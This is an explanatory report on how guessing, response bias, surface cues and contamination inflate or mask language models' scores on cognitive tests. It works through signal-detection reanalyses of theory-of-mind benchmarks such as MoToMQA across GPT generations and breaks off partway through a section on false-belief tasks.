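# Guessing and response bias in tests of language models' cognitive abilities, across model generations

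## How guessing and response bias get into a test score

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text and continues whatever text it receives. Since about 2020, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have given these models tests designed for people, such as stories with questions about what a character believes, sentences to judge as grammatical or not, school arithmetic and multiple-choice exams. They often compare results across model generations, which are major releases in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. In a typical finding, one generation scores about as well as a coin toss and the next scores about as well as an adult.

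Researchers infer a model's ability from its answers, but a model can also get an item right by guessing. It can have a response bias, a tendency to give one kind of answer (yes, true, the first option) whatever the question. The item may contain a surface cue, a feature of the wording or format that lets the model find the right answer without the ability being tested. The item or a close copy of it may also have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Examiners and psychologists met most of these problems long before language models existed, and the tools they built for testing people can be used on models with some care.

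### What a respondent can score without reading the question

Take a test of 100 statements, each true or false, with 50 of each kind. A respondent who answers "true" every time scores 50%, which is also what a coin would score on average. Now make all 100 statements true. The coin still scores about 50%, while the respondent who always answers "true" scores 100%, with no more ability than before. (Google's model LaMDA did answer "true" to everything in one well-known test, the subject of the next section.)

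The chance level of a test is the score expected from answering without using the questions' content. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, put it at 50% for items with two options and 20% for items with five, if the respondent guesses blindly. A single figure is misleading when the correct answers are unevenly distributed across the options, because always choosing the option that is most often correct scores higher than guessing at random.

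Guessing on true-or-false items sometimes produces a score of 60%, so a researcher needs to know how likely guessing alone is to produce a score at least as high as the one observed. The binomial test calculates this by adding up the probabilities of all such scores. It assumes that the answers are independent and that each has a 1/k chance of being right, where k is the number of options. On 20 true-or-false items, a guesser gets 14 or more right about 5.8% of the time and 15 or more right about 2.1% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a model therefore needs at least 15 right answers out of 20, or 59 out of 100, before guessing becomes an implausible explanation.

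A binomial test can rule out random guessing as a likely explanation for a score, but it can't rule out response bias. If 60 of 100 statements are true, a respondent who always answers "true" gets 60 right. Random guessing would produce a score that high less than 3% of the time, so the score passes the binomial test as better than chance. To do better than always answering "true", a respondent has to get more than 60 right.

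Repeated answers to the same item are also not independent observations. Researchers often put an item to a model many times because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model with a fixed preference for "true" answers one true statement correctly 100 times out of 100. A binomial test that counts each answer separately gives a tiny p-value, but the researcher has learned only how the model responds to one statement, and the fixed preference had an even chance of matching the correct answer. Requiring consistent answers doesn't solve this problem. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser has about a one in ten million chance of answering a five-option question correctly ten times in a row. Ten correct answers therefore rule out random guessing on that item, but a model that always picks option B would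 also pass whenever B is correct.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses psychologists' term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of treating single model responses as though they were separate participants. The mistake matters more when responses to the same item are more alike. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), had 8,830 responses to the same 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to one prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, that reduced the effective sample size to roughly 1,716. The published error margins should have been about 2.3 times wider, though the direction of every main effect stayed the same.

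Asking several questions about one story causes the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for questions sharing a passage. The remedy is to average the repeated answers to each item, then treat the items, or the stories, as the sample. When two generations have taken the same test, comparing them item by item can also make the estimated gap more precise. If the two sets of scores are equally spread and correlate at 0.5 across items, Miller's formula gives the paired comparison half the variance of an unpaired one.

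Miller also warns against the common shortcut of setting a model's temperature (the amount of randomness in its choice of words) to zero so that it always gives its most likely answer. A model with a 55% chance of answering each item correctly would score about 55% when its answers vary, but the same model would score 100% at temperature zero.

### The correction for guessing

Suppose a respondent knows the answers to a share s of the items and picks blindly among k options on the rest. The expected score is

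p = s + (1 − s)/k.

Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, use this model, with k = 5, to simulate medical examinations. Solving it for s gives the correction for guessing:

s = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

The correction for guessing rescales a score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. A score of 60% on five-option questions corrects to (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.50, which credits the respondent with knowing half the answers. The same 60% on true-or-false items corrects to (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20. Teachers know another version of the formula, which Kanzow and colleagues trace to 1924. It takes the number of right answers and subtracts 1/(k − 1) of the number of wrong ones, where k is the number of options per question. The two versions agree when the respondent answers every item.

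On any one test, the correction for guessing multiplies every gap between generations by the same factor. A rise from 55% to 80% on true-or-false items becomes a rise from 10% to 60%, which is twice as large. The correction cannot reverse the order of two models or make a jump disappear. In simulations by Pink and colleagues, three different scoring rules passed and failed exactly the same candidates once the pass marks matched. The correction matters most when the tests have different formats. If an old model scored 50% on a true-or-false test and a new one scored 50% on a five-option test, the raw scores show no progress, but the corrected scores rise from 0% to 37.5%.

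The formula assumes that a respondent either knows an answer or has no idea, but real respondents have partial knowledge. Someone who never knows the answer to a five-option question but can always rule out three of the options will score 50%. The corrected score will imply that they know 37.5% of the answers, when they know none.

Biased guessing also makes the correction for guessing unreliable. If the first option is right on 40% of the questions in a five-option test, a respondent who always picks it earns a corrected score of 25% without knowing anything. Scores below chance become negative. For example, 30% on a true-or-false test corrects to −40%, which cannot be the share of answers the respondent knew. A small negative value may be bad luck, but a large one over many items means that something is systematically pushing the respondent towards wrong answers, and the researcher should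 find out what.

Examiners have tried to deter guessing instead of correcting for it, by penalising wrong answers and letting candidates leave questions blank. This works only if candidates do leave some blank. When *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared scoring schemes on 31 language models, the GPT models rarely abstained, and the ranking of the models was much the same with the penalty as under plain accuracy.

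### Separating sensitivity from bias

The correction for guessing uses only the number of right answers. To detect a response bias one has to look at which answers were right, and signal detection theory, long a standard tool in the psychology of perception, does this with two rates. Count "true" as the positive answer. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that the respondent calls true. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that the respondent also calls true. Then

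d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2.

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.10) = −1.28. These measures assume that the respondent gets some amount of evidence from each item and answers "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d', is how well the respondent separates items whose correct answer is yes from those whose correct answer is no, apart from any preference for one answer. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the respondent needs before saying yes, and it is positive when the respondent is reluctant to say yes and negative when the respondent says it readily.

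The table shows four invented models on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements. The last column gives the score each would get if 80% of the statements were true.

| Model | H | FA | Accuracy, balanced test | d' | c | Accuracy, 80% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 82% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 | 58% |
| C | 0.74 | 0.26 | 74% | 1.28 | 0 | 74% |
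| D | 0.99 | 0.85 | 57% | 1.28 | −1.69 | 82% |

Models A and B have the same accuracy on the balanced test, but A calls half of the false statements true, while B calls half of the true statements false. On the unbalanced test, their scores differ by 24 points entirely because of the mix of items. Response bias also affects scores on the balanced test. If D, A and C were three successive generations of one family, their accuracy on that test would rise from 57% to 70% to 74%. This would look like a growing ability, even though sensitivity had not changed.

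Two models can get nearly the same score with opposite response biases. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small open models on a test of when to call a software tool. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on items that need the tool and items that don't, was 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma seldom used the tool, even when it was needed, while Phi used it most of the time, often when it wasn't.

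A respondent who always answers "true" has H = 1 and FA = 1, and z is infinite at 1. Researchers therefore adjust the counts slightly, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) does in measuring how readily models refuse requests. With the usual adjustment and 100 items of each kind, the always-true respondent scores d' = 0 and c = −2.58, which correctly indicates no sensitivity and a strong bias toward "true". Sensitivity and bias cannot be separated if every item has the same right answer, however many items there are. A test with no false statements, for example, has no false-alarm rate.

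The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of item. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) studied how well models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal spreads for every model it tested. When the spreads differ, d' shifts somewhat with the criterion, so a small change in d' between two models with very different biases deserves little weight. The criterion's value also depends on the mix of examples in the benchmark, as Dong and colleagues point out, so a c of +0.5 on one test may not mean the same reluctance as +0.5 on another.

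Response bias cannot explain a d' clearly below zero. Laubrock (2026) makes this argument in *Represented but misread* for judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A preference for answering "human" applies to all texts alike, so it cannot make AI texts look more human than the human ones. A respondent with a clearly negative d' is detecting a real difference between the two kinds of text but interpreting it backwards.

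### Matching the control to the confound

Guessing adds noise to a test score, which researchers can reduce by using more items and account for by comparing the score with the chance level. Response bias does not average out, because it pushes the respondent's answers in the same direction on every item. The usual controls are to make each option correct equally often and to add control items, which are minimally changed versions of the original items with a different correct answer, so that a respondent with a fixed answering habit gets them wrong.

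The test that Dong and colleagues built uses both paired scenarios and reversed questions. In one scenario, a room is very dry and the model must judge whether using a humidifier would be wise. In its pair, the room is dangerously wet. Both require the same knowledge about humidifiers but have opposite answers, so a model that approves of humidifiers regardless of the room gets one wrong. Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, so that the model must judge whether using the tool would be a mistake. This separates a reluctance to recommend action from a bias toward the word "No", because both favor "No" on the original question, but the reluctance favors "Yes" on the reversed one.

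Surface cues are harder to correct for, because signal detection theory doesn't protect against them. Suppose the false statements in a test are longer than the true ones. A model that responds to length will have many hits and few false alarms, so its d' will be high, but that d' will reflect sensitivity to length. Researchers can check how well a test can be answered from surface cues alone by training a simple classifier on the wording or by withholding the part of each item that the ability would need. Dong and colleagues trained such a classifier on the text of their questions, and it stayed at chance on situations involving tools it had not seen.

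Contamination also looks like ability on every statistic described so far. Test writers can control for it by writing new items after the model's training data ends. OpenAI did something like this for its September 2026 model, described in *GPT-6 Astra*. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the new model scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because those flaws might have been in both models' training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. The scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%, and the gap between the models widened from 21.5 points to 33.5.

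It is unclear how much of the fall is due to contamination, because recent flaws may be harder to exploit. The control is also slightly imperfect, since some of the training data was collected as late as 6 August 2026, inside the three-month window, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Still, the control did not shrink the newer model's lead.

### Performance and ability

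All of these confounds except response bias mostly inflate scores, but low scores cannot be taken at face value either. Performance is what a model does on a given test, with its instructions and scoring rule. Ability is what the model could do if nothing irrelevant stood in the way, and a test can underestimate it as easily as overestimate it. A model may score below its ability because it has an unhelpful response criterion, fails to infer the required answer format, or represents the relevant information internally without using it in the answer.

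Laubrock offers evidence for the last of these. He compared the answers of six openly available models with the output of linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. He did this before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The probes classified statements as true or false, including negated statements, with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several models still answered these questions poorly before the further training, which corrected their answers. But when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the further training lowered the d' of their answers by 0.34 on average.

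Probe results need caution, because a classifier can extract information from a network even if the network could never use it. A pilot study in the same paper supports a similar point without probes. When asked whether short chat messages came from a person or an AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 7% and 14% of their own messages AI-written, respectively. But for a pair made up of one AI message and one human message, Claude's confidence ratings ordered the two correctly 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where chance is 50%. Most of Claude's apparent inability to recognise its own writing therefore came from a very high threshold for answering "AI". GPT-5.4's ratings ordered the pairs correctly 53% to 73% of the time.

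A jump in scores between generations can therefore have at least two explanations. The newer model may have gained an ability, or it may have become better at showing one that the older model already had in some form. Both are improvements, and the difference may not matter to a user, but it should matter to someone extrapolating a trend in abilities.

### What changed from one GPT to the next

Developers change several things between releases, so a newer model isn't necessarily larger. Three kinds of training come up repeatedly. Instruction tuning further trains a text-predicting model to follow requests and answer questions. Training on human feedback rewards the model for answers that people prefer. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, teaches OpenAI's later models to produce a chain of thought, meaning written intermediate reasoning that comes before the final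 answer. Any of the three could change a model's answering habits as well as its abilities.

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) but did not disclose the size of GPT-4. Its 2022 work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of GPT-3.5, found that people preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. According to 9to5Mac, GPT-5 replaced both GPT-4o and several separate reasoning models, and its defining feature was automatic routing between quick answers and longer reasoning. A score for "GPT-5" may therefore depend on which of these the question triggered.

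Less is public about the latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, but its training section gives no parameter count. The newest release, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November 2026 in two versions, Astra and the cheaper Sol. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, and that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less to use than GPT-6 Astra.

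| Release | Date | What is publicly known to have changed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Trained to predict text; no instruction tuning | 175 billion parameters |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Instruction tuning and human feedback | Not published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | New base model that also accepts images; human feedback | Withheld |
| o1 | September 2024 | Reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering | Not published |
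| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Automatic routing between quick answers and longer reasoning (9to5Mac) | Not published |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not a fine-tune of an earlier model; more than 10 trillion tokens (word pieces) of text; some training data written by GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 (OpenAI) | Not published |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Better results on coding and professional tasks at lower cost; little on how OpenAI achieved this (Rojas) | Not published |

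## True-or-false questions about nested beliefs: from chance in GPT-3.5 to 89% in GPT-4

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what other people believe, want, know or feel. Psychologists call it higher-order when one mental state is nested inside another, as in "Ana thinks that Ben wants Carla to know". In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) gave five language models and about 29,000 people a true-or-false test of such statements. GPT-3.5 got 52.5% of the statements right, where chance is 50%. GPT-4 got 88.6%, and people got 90.4%.

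Most of the team worked at Google. In a preprint with the same title, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) concluded that the best models "have developed a generalised capacity for ToM". In the journal version, this became "some ToM capabilities". Both versions leave open whether the models have the same ability as people, and suggest that the models' ability depends on their size as well as their training.

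### Seven stories and 140 statements

The test is called MoToMQA, short for Multi-Order Theory of Mind Question & Answer. It follows the format of the Imposing Memory Task, an established psychological test for adults. Street and colleagues wrote seven new stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters in an ordinary social situation, such as rivalry at work or an affair. Each story comes with 20 true-or-false statements, ten about characters' mental states and ten about social facts in the story.

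The order of a statement is the number of mental states in it, including the respondent's own. "Ana thinks that Ben wants Carla to know" has order four, because the respondent has to believe something about what Ana thinks Ben wants Carla to know. The statements run from order two to six. Every story has one true and one false statement at each order, which makes 14 statements per order and 70 in all. The factual statements contain two to six simple propositions, to match the length of the statements about mental states, and half of them are true. They require a respondent to understand and remember the story, but not to infer anything about a character's mind.

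Each model received every statement four times, once for each combination of two prompts and two answer orders. One prompt used the instructions given to people, including a request to read the story "twice in your head". The other dropped the instructions and added the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". With each prompt, the question asked either whether the statement was "true or false" or whether it was "false or true". The 70 theory-of-mind statements gave 280 trials per model, and the factual statements gave another 280.

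Street and colleagues scored the models on next-word probabilities instead of written answers. They added up the probabilities that a model gave to "True", "true" and "TRUE", divided by the total for those three and the same three spellings of "false", and recorded the answer as "true" if the result was above 50%. A model therefore could not lose marks by refusing to answer or by using the wrong format, but it also could not write any reasoning before it answered.

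The human participants lived in the UK, spoke English as a first language and judged one statement each. Half could still see the story when they answered and half could not, whereas the models always had the story in their input. To get one answer per statement and condition, as with the models, the researchers took the majority answer of the roughly 52 people in each group. The human score of 90.4%, which GPT-4 came close to, is therefore the share of cases in which the majority was right. A typical adult might well have scored lower, possibly by a lot. If everyone had a 60% chance of being right on every statement, for example, majorities of 51 people would be right about 93% of the time.

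The researchers also adjusted the statements for human readers. In a pilot study with 1,440 people, they found 17 statements that participants did badly on, and they reworded 14 statements and one story to remove ambiguities. This was a sensible way to improve the test, but they didn't check in a similar way for wording that confused a model.

### What the models answered

The table gives accuracy on both kinds of statement and how often each respondent answered "true" under each answer order. Half of the statements were true.

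| Respondent | Theory of mind correct | Facts correct | Said "true" when asked "true or false?" | Said "true" when asked "false or true?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 62.9% | 43.9% | 22.9% |
| PaLM | 59.3% | 59.6% | 73.2% | 47.1% |
| Flan-PaLM | 84.3% | 93.6% | 58.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4 | 88.6% | 94.3% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| People (majority) | 90.4% | 97.5% | 55.4% | 53.9% |

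LaMDA, a Google model with 35 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, called every statement true. Because the test was balanced, this earned it exactly 50%. (The paper lists LaMDA at 55% on order six, which must be a slip, since half of those statements were false.)

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were more likely to give whichever answer the question mentioned first. Swapping the order of the two options changed GPT-3.5's rate of "true" answers by 21 percentage points and PaLM's by 26, while the stories and statements stayed the same. The order made almost no difference for Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 or the human majority. Changing the prompt, including simplifying the instructions, had no significant effect on any model's accuracy.

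Answer order still matters in some newer models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the average bias towards the first option was only 2.1 points, but some conditions showed larger effects, mostly with GPT-5-mini. That model favoured the first option when it restated its view freely, but favoured the last option by 23 points when it had to answer yes or no. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), a comparison across languages, also found small average order effects, with Mistral as the clearest exception. Researchers comparing generations therefore can't assume that the problem disappeared with GPT-4, or that one correction will suit every question format.

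Street and colleagues used a binomial test to compare the weak models with chance. GPT-3.5's theory-of-mind score was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.437), but PaLM's was (p = 0.002). PaLM's result is shaky because the test treats the 280 trials as independent, although they are 70 statements presented four times each. If PaLM had given the same answer to a statement every time, its score would amount to 41 or 42 right out of 70, and a guesser would score at least that far from half 12% to 19% of the time. PaLM's answers did change with the answer order, so the correct p-value lies between 0.002 and those figures. It would not be significant if the four scores for each statement correlated at about 0.5 or more.

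The evidence for a difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is much stronger. Street and colleagues compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses the trials that one model got right and the other got wrong, and obtained a chi-square of 76.3. Even if the four presentations of a statement carried no more information than one, that figure would fall to about 19, still far larger than chance would produce. The same adjustment would reduce the chi-square for people's reported advantage over Flan-PaLM from 5.7 (p = 0.017) to about 1.4, which is not statistically significant.

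### Separating sensitivity from bias

Accuracy alone does not show whether GPT-3.5's preference for "false" was hiding some ability. Street and colleagues do not report sensitivity (d') or the criterion (c), so the values below were calculated for this report from their published totals.

GPT-3.5 was right on 323 of all 560 trials, half of which had true statements. It said "true" on 43.9% of the 280 trials with one answer order and 22.9% of the 280 with the other, or 187 times in total. Each of those answers was either a hit or a false alarm, so

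hits + false alarms = 187

hits + (280 − false alarms) = 323.

The solution is 115 hits and 72 false alarms. The hit rate is 115/280 = 0.41 and the false-alarm rate is 72/280 = 0.26. The formulas from the previous section then give d' = 0.43 and c = +0.44. The same steps work for the other respondents.

| Respondent | Hits (of 280) | False alarms (of 280) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 280 | 280 | 0 | −2.9 (adjusted) |
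| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 72 | 0.43 | +0.44 |
| PaLM | 195 | 142 | 0.50 | −0.27 |
| Flan-PaLM | 272 | 54 | 2.77 | −0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 249 | 17 | 2.77 | +0.16 |
| People (majority) | 276 | 30 | 3.43 | −0.47 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were about equally bad at telling true statements from false ones, and the difference of 0.07 between them is well within sampling error. GPT-3.5 was biased toward answering "false" and PaLM toward answering "true". If 80% of the statements had been true, PaLM would have scored about 66% and GPT-3.5 about 48%. If 80% had been false, GPT-3.5 would have scored about 68% and PaLM about 53%.

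Flan-PaLM and GPT-4 also had the same sensitivity, so GPT-4's small lead in accuracy over the whole test came from a difference in their thresholds for answering "true". Flan-PaLM accepted 54 false statements and rejected only eight true ones. The human majority also made most of its mistakes by accepting false statements, perhaps because some of those statements are plausible. If so, the negative c partly reflects the test rather than a habit of the respondent.

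Almost all of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came from higher sensitivity. With the same d' but no bias, GPT-3.5 would have scored 58.4% on the whole test instead of 57.7%, and GPT-4 would have scored 91.7% instead of 91.4%. Removing the bias therefore narrows the gap between them only from 33.8 points to 33.3. Bias would have mattered more on an unbalanced test, where the gap would have been about 42 points if 80% of the statements were true and about 25 points if 80% were false.

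This calculation combines theory-of-mind and factual statements because the paper reports the rates of "true" answers only for the two together. It also averages over two answer orders, which slightly understates the sensitivity of GPT-3.5 and PaLM because their criteria differed between the orders. A better measure would be how often a model gave a higher probability of "true" to a true statement than to a false one, which would not depend on the 50% cut-off. Street and colleagues have made the data public.

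### GPT-3.5 on another true-or-false test

GPT-3.5's bias against answering "true" also appeared in a study with different questions. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, gave several models the same problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. One set of problems came from bAbI, a collection of very short stories with questions that require combining several facts. Each true-or-false question proposed an answer, which was correct in one condition and incorrect in the other.

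GPT-3.5 was right 93% of the time when the correct answer was "false" and only 16% of the time when it was "true". GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, scored 97% and 68%. The small open model Gemma had the opposite bias, scoring 19% on "false" items and 99% on "true" ones. The same formulas as before give a d' of about 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and about 2.3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gain over GPT-3.5 on this test is 51 points on "true" items and 4 points on "false" ones, so the measured gain between generations depends heavily on which items a researcher picks.

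GPT-3.5 could solve many of these problems, even though its true-or-false average of 54.5% looks like guessing. It got 53% right when it answered in its own words, where a lucky guess is much less likely. Song and colleagues also had people check the models' written reasoning. On the items whose answer was "true", GPT-3.5's reasoning was correct 49% of the time, three times as often as its final answer.

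The explanation seems to be that models often chose "true" or "false" before working out the problem. When Song and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to solve the problem before choosing, the difference between its two accuracies fell from 76 points to 28. On a set of school arithmetic problems, replacing "True or False" with "Yes or No" cut its accuracy on affirmative items from 76% to 49%, but made no difference when it was told to solve the problem first. MoToMQA's scoring always uses an answer given before any reasoning, the condition in which GPT-3.5 did worst. The comparison is only suggestive, because Song and colleagues used a chat version of GPT-3.5 and Street and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct.

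### Did GPT-3.5 fail at theory of mind?

The study's best evidence on this is GPT-3.5's score on the factual statements, 62.9%. These statements concern things plainly stated in a 200-word story that was in the model's input. A model that can't reliably say what happened in a story will also fail questions about what the characters think, regardless of its theory of mind.

Street and colleagues write in their discussion that PaLM and GPT-3.5 "performed well on factual tasks" but did badly on theory of mind. They take this as a sign that the two models lack a general capacity for theory of mind. Their results do not support the premise. PaLM did almost equally well on both kinds of task, with 167 factual trials and 166 theory-of-mind trials correct. GPT-3.5 did about 10 points better on the factual tasks, but its score on them was still only 62.9%, when guessing would get 50%.

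Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy rose by 36.1 points on theory of mind statements and by 31.4 points on factual statements, which need no theory of mind. Because the gains are similar, they more likely came from a general improvement, such as better reading or a better understanding of the task. The difference between the two gains doesn't measure growth in theory of mind, since GPT-4 was near the ceiling on facts and had less room to improve there.

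GPT-3.5's failure may still be partly specific to theory of mind. If it said "true" equally often to both kinds of statement, its d' was about 0.7 on facts and 0.1 on mental states. GPT-4, Flan-PaLM and the human majority also did somewhat better on facts. The published test of GPT-3.5's difference gives p = 0.013, but it again treats repeated presentations as independent. Counting each statement once would raise the p-value to about 0.2. The study shows that GPT-3.5 did badly at this kind of question about stories, but it is weak evidence that the model failed because it lacked theory of mind.

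### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

Two of the five models, PaLM and Flan-PaLM, have 540 billion parameters and the same original training. The only known difference is that Flan-PaLM was then instruction-tuned. PaLM scored 59.3% on theory of mind and Flan-PaLM 84.3%. On facts they scored 59.6% and 93.6%, so instruction tuning improved recall of facts (34 points) more than theory of mind (25 points). It also removed the effect of answer order and raised sensitivity (d') from 0.50 to 2.77, as large a change as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

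*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the tuning data, which contain 1,836 tasks written as instructions, some with worked examples. The tuning probably taught PaLM to use what it already knew when asked a question in this form, since it is hard to believe that a model trained on hundreds of billions of words could not follow a 200-word story beforehand. Laubrock found that further training corrected models' answers about statements they already represented correctly, which supports this interpretation.

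Street and colleagues instead suggest, as a hypothesis for further research, that the potential for theory of mind may arise between 175 billion parameters, the size they give for GPT-3.5, and 540 billion, and that models then need fine-tuning to realise it. The upper end is reasonable, since a 540-billion-parameter model did succeed after tuning. The lower end rests entirely on GPT-3.5, the only smaller model in the study with instruction tuning. Its size is also uncertain, because the preprint's appendix says that OpenAI has not disclosed it.

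Even if the figure of 175 billion is right, GPT-3.5 and Flan-PaLM differ in training text and tuning data as well as size, and the choice of tuning data can outweigh a very large difference in size. In a comparison by Longpre and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model tuned on the Flan data scored 50.3% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, while a model 58 times larger with different instruction tuning scored 49.1%.

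*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) reports a similar result on tasks that the models had not been tuned on, scored by how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Tuning raised the score of one 11-billion-parameter model from 30.2 to 62.0. Another tuned model of the same size scored only 32.3, probably because its tuning data phrased instructions very differently. InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, scored 52.1. GPT-3.5's failure on MoToMQA could therefore reflect a poor match between its tuning and these particular questions. Giving MoToMQA to Flan models of increasing size, up to 540 billion parameters, would be a fair test of the size threshold because they have the same tuning.

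Instruction tuning may also have taught some theory of mind directly. Street and colleagues say they obtained their results "without any ToM-specific finetuning", but the Flan data include 1,556 tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection. A public task named in that collection's style, *task151 tomqa find location easy clean*, consists of stories in which someone moves an object while another character is away. The model must say where the object is or where a character will look for it. It is unconfirmed whether Flan-PaLM trained on this task. If it did, the stories were much simpler than those in MoToMQA, and the training would not explain the 34-point gain on facts.

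### How deep the nesting really goes

GPT-4 scored 93% on statements of order six and the human majority scored 82%, but the difference is not statistically significant by the paper's test. With only 14 statements at each order, 11 percentage points amount to about one and a half statements. The paper's abstract still says that GPT-4 "exceeds adult performance" at this order.

The same problem affects the other differences between orders. GPT-4 fell from 95% at order three to 73% at order four and then rose again, while the human majority rose from 82% at order four to 98% at order five. Street and colleagues speculate that people switch to a new cognitive process at order five and that GPT-4 may have learnt the pattern from human text, but two or three awkward statements at order four would produce much the same curve.

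It is also unclear whether the order-six statements require six levels of reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question can mention many minds and still have an easy answer. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone put a cake in a cupboard, and all know that the others saw it, that one event is enough to work out where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. The paper defines a question's effective order as the number of different events in the story needed to settle its successive layers, so the cake question has an effective order of one.

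On this measure, MoToMQA is much shallower than its labels suggest. The average effective order was 1.00 for statements labelled order two and only 2.00 for those labelled order six, and no statement went above three. Part of the difference comes from how Street et al. count orders, since they include the respondent's own mental state and some verbs that are side by side rather than nested. But in 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested layers, the story spells out the nested mental state, so a reader can find the answer in one sentence. You et al. used a language model to annotate the statements, so the exact figures depend on its annotations.

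These shortcuts make GPT-4's 93% less impressive, but they do not explain the gap between the generations, because GPT-3.5 could have used them too and scored 41% at order six. If anything, they are another reason to think that something other than deep nesting caused GPT-3.5's trouble. Changing the prompt or the answer order would not reveal such shortcuts. The design has no condition in which a model sees the statements without the stories, which would have shown how far the wording alone gives away the answers.

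You and colleagues wrote a stricter test, HopToM, in which every layer of a question depends on a different event and respondents must answer without being given options. When answering directly, four recent models averaged 73.5% on questions about one character's belief and 20.0% on questions with four nested beliefs (equivalent to order five in MoToMQA). The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People who could not reread the stories got 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, but 41.7% of control questions that mentioned as many minds and allowed a shortcut. When the models could reason at length before answering, which no model in the MoToMQA study could do, their average for four nested beliefs rose to 60.5% on the prose versions of the stories.

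## False-belief stories scored all or nothing

The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which a character believes something the reader knows is untrue and the respondent has to work out what the character will think or do. The task doesn't require deeply nested beliefs. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the respondent must say where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

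The right answer is the basket. A respondent can reach it by tracking what Sally saw, or just by naming the place where the marble isn't. If every story in a test contains a false belief, both methods earn full marks. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave such stories to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA2 and about 50 people. All scored close to 100%, on newly written stories as well as published ones, so the test showed no difference between the two GPT generations.

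Kosinski (2023) posted *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* as a preprint in February 2023, revised it after criticism, and published it in the journal PNAS in 2024. The revised test adds stories in which the character's belief is true, and it uses all-or-nothing scoring, so a model gets credit for a task only if it answers every linked question correctly. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%.

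### Sixteen answers for one point

Kosinski's test has 40 tasks. In half of them a container has the wrong label, and in the other half someone moves an object while another character is away. In one task of the first kind, a bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag, reads the label without looking inside.

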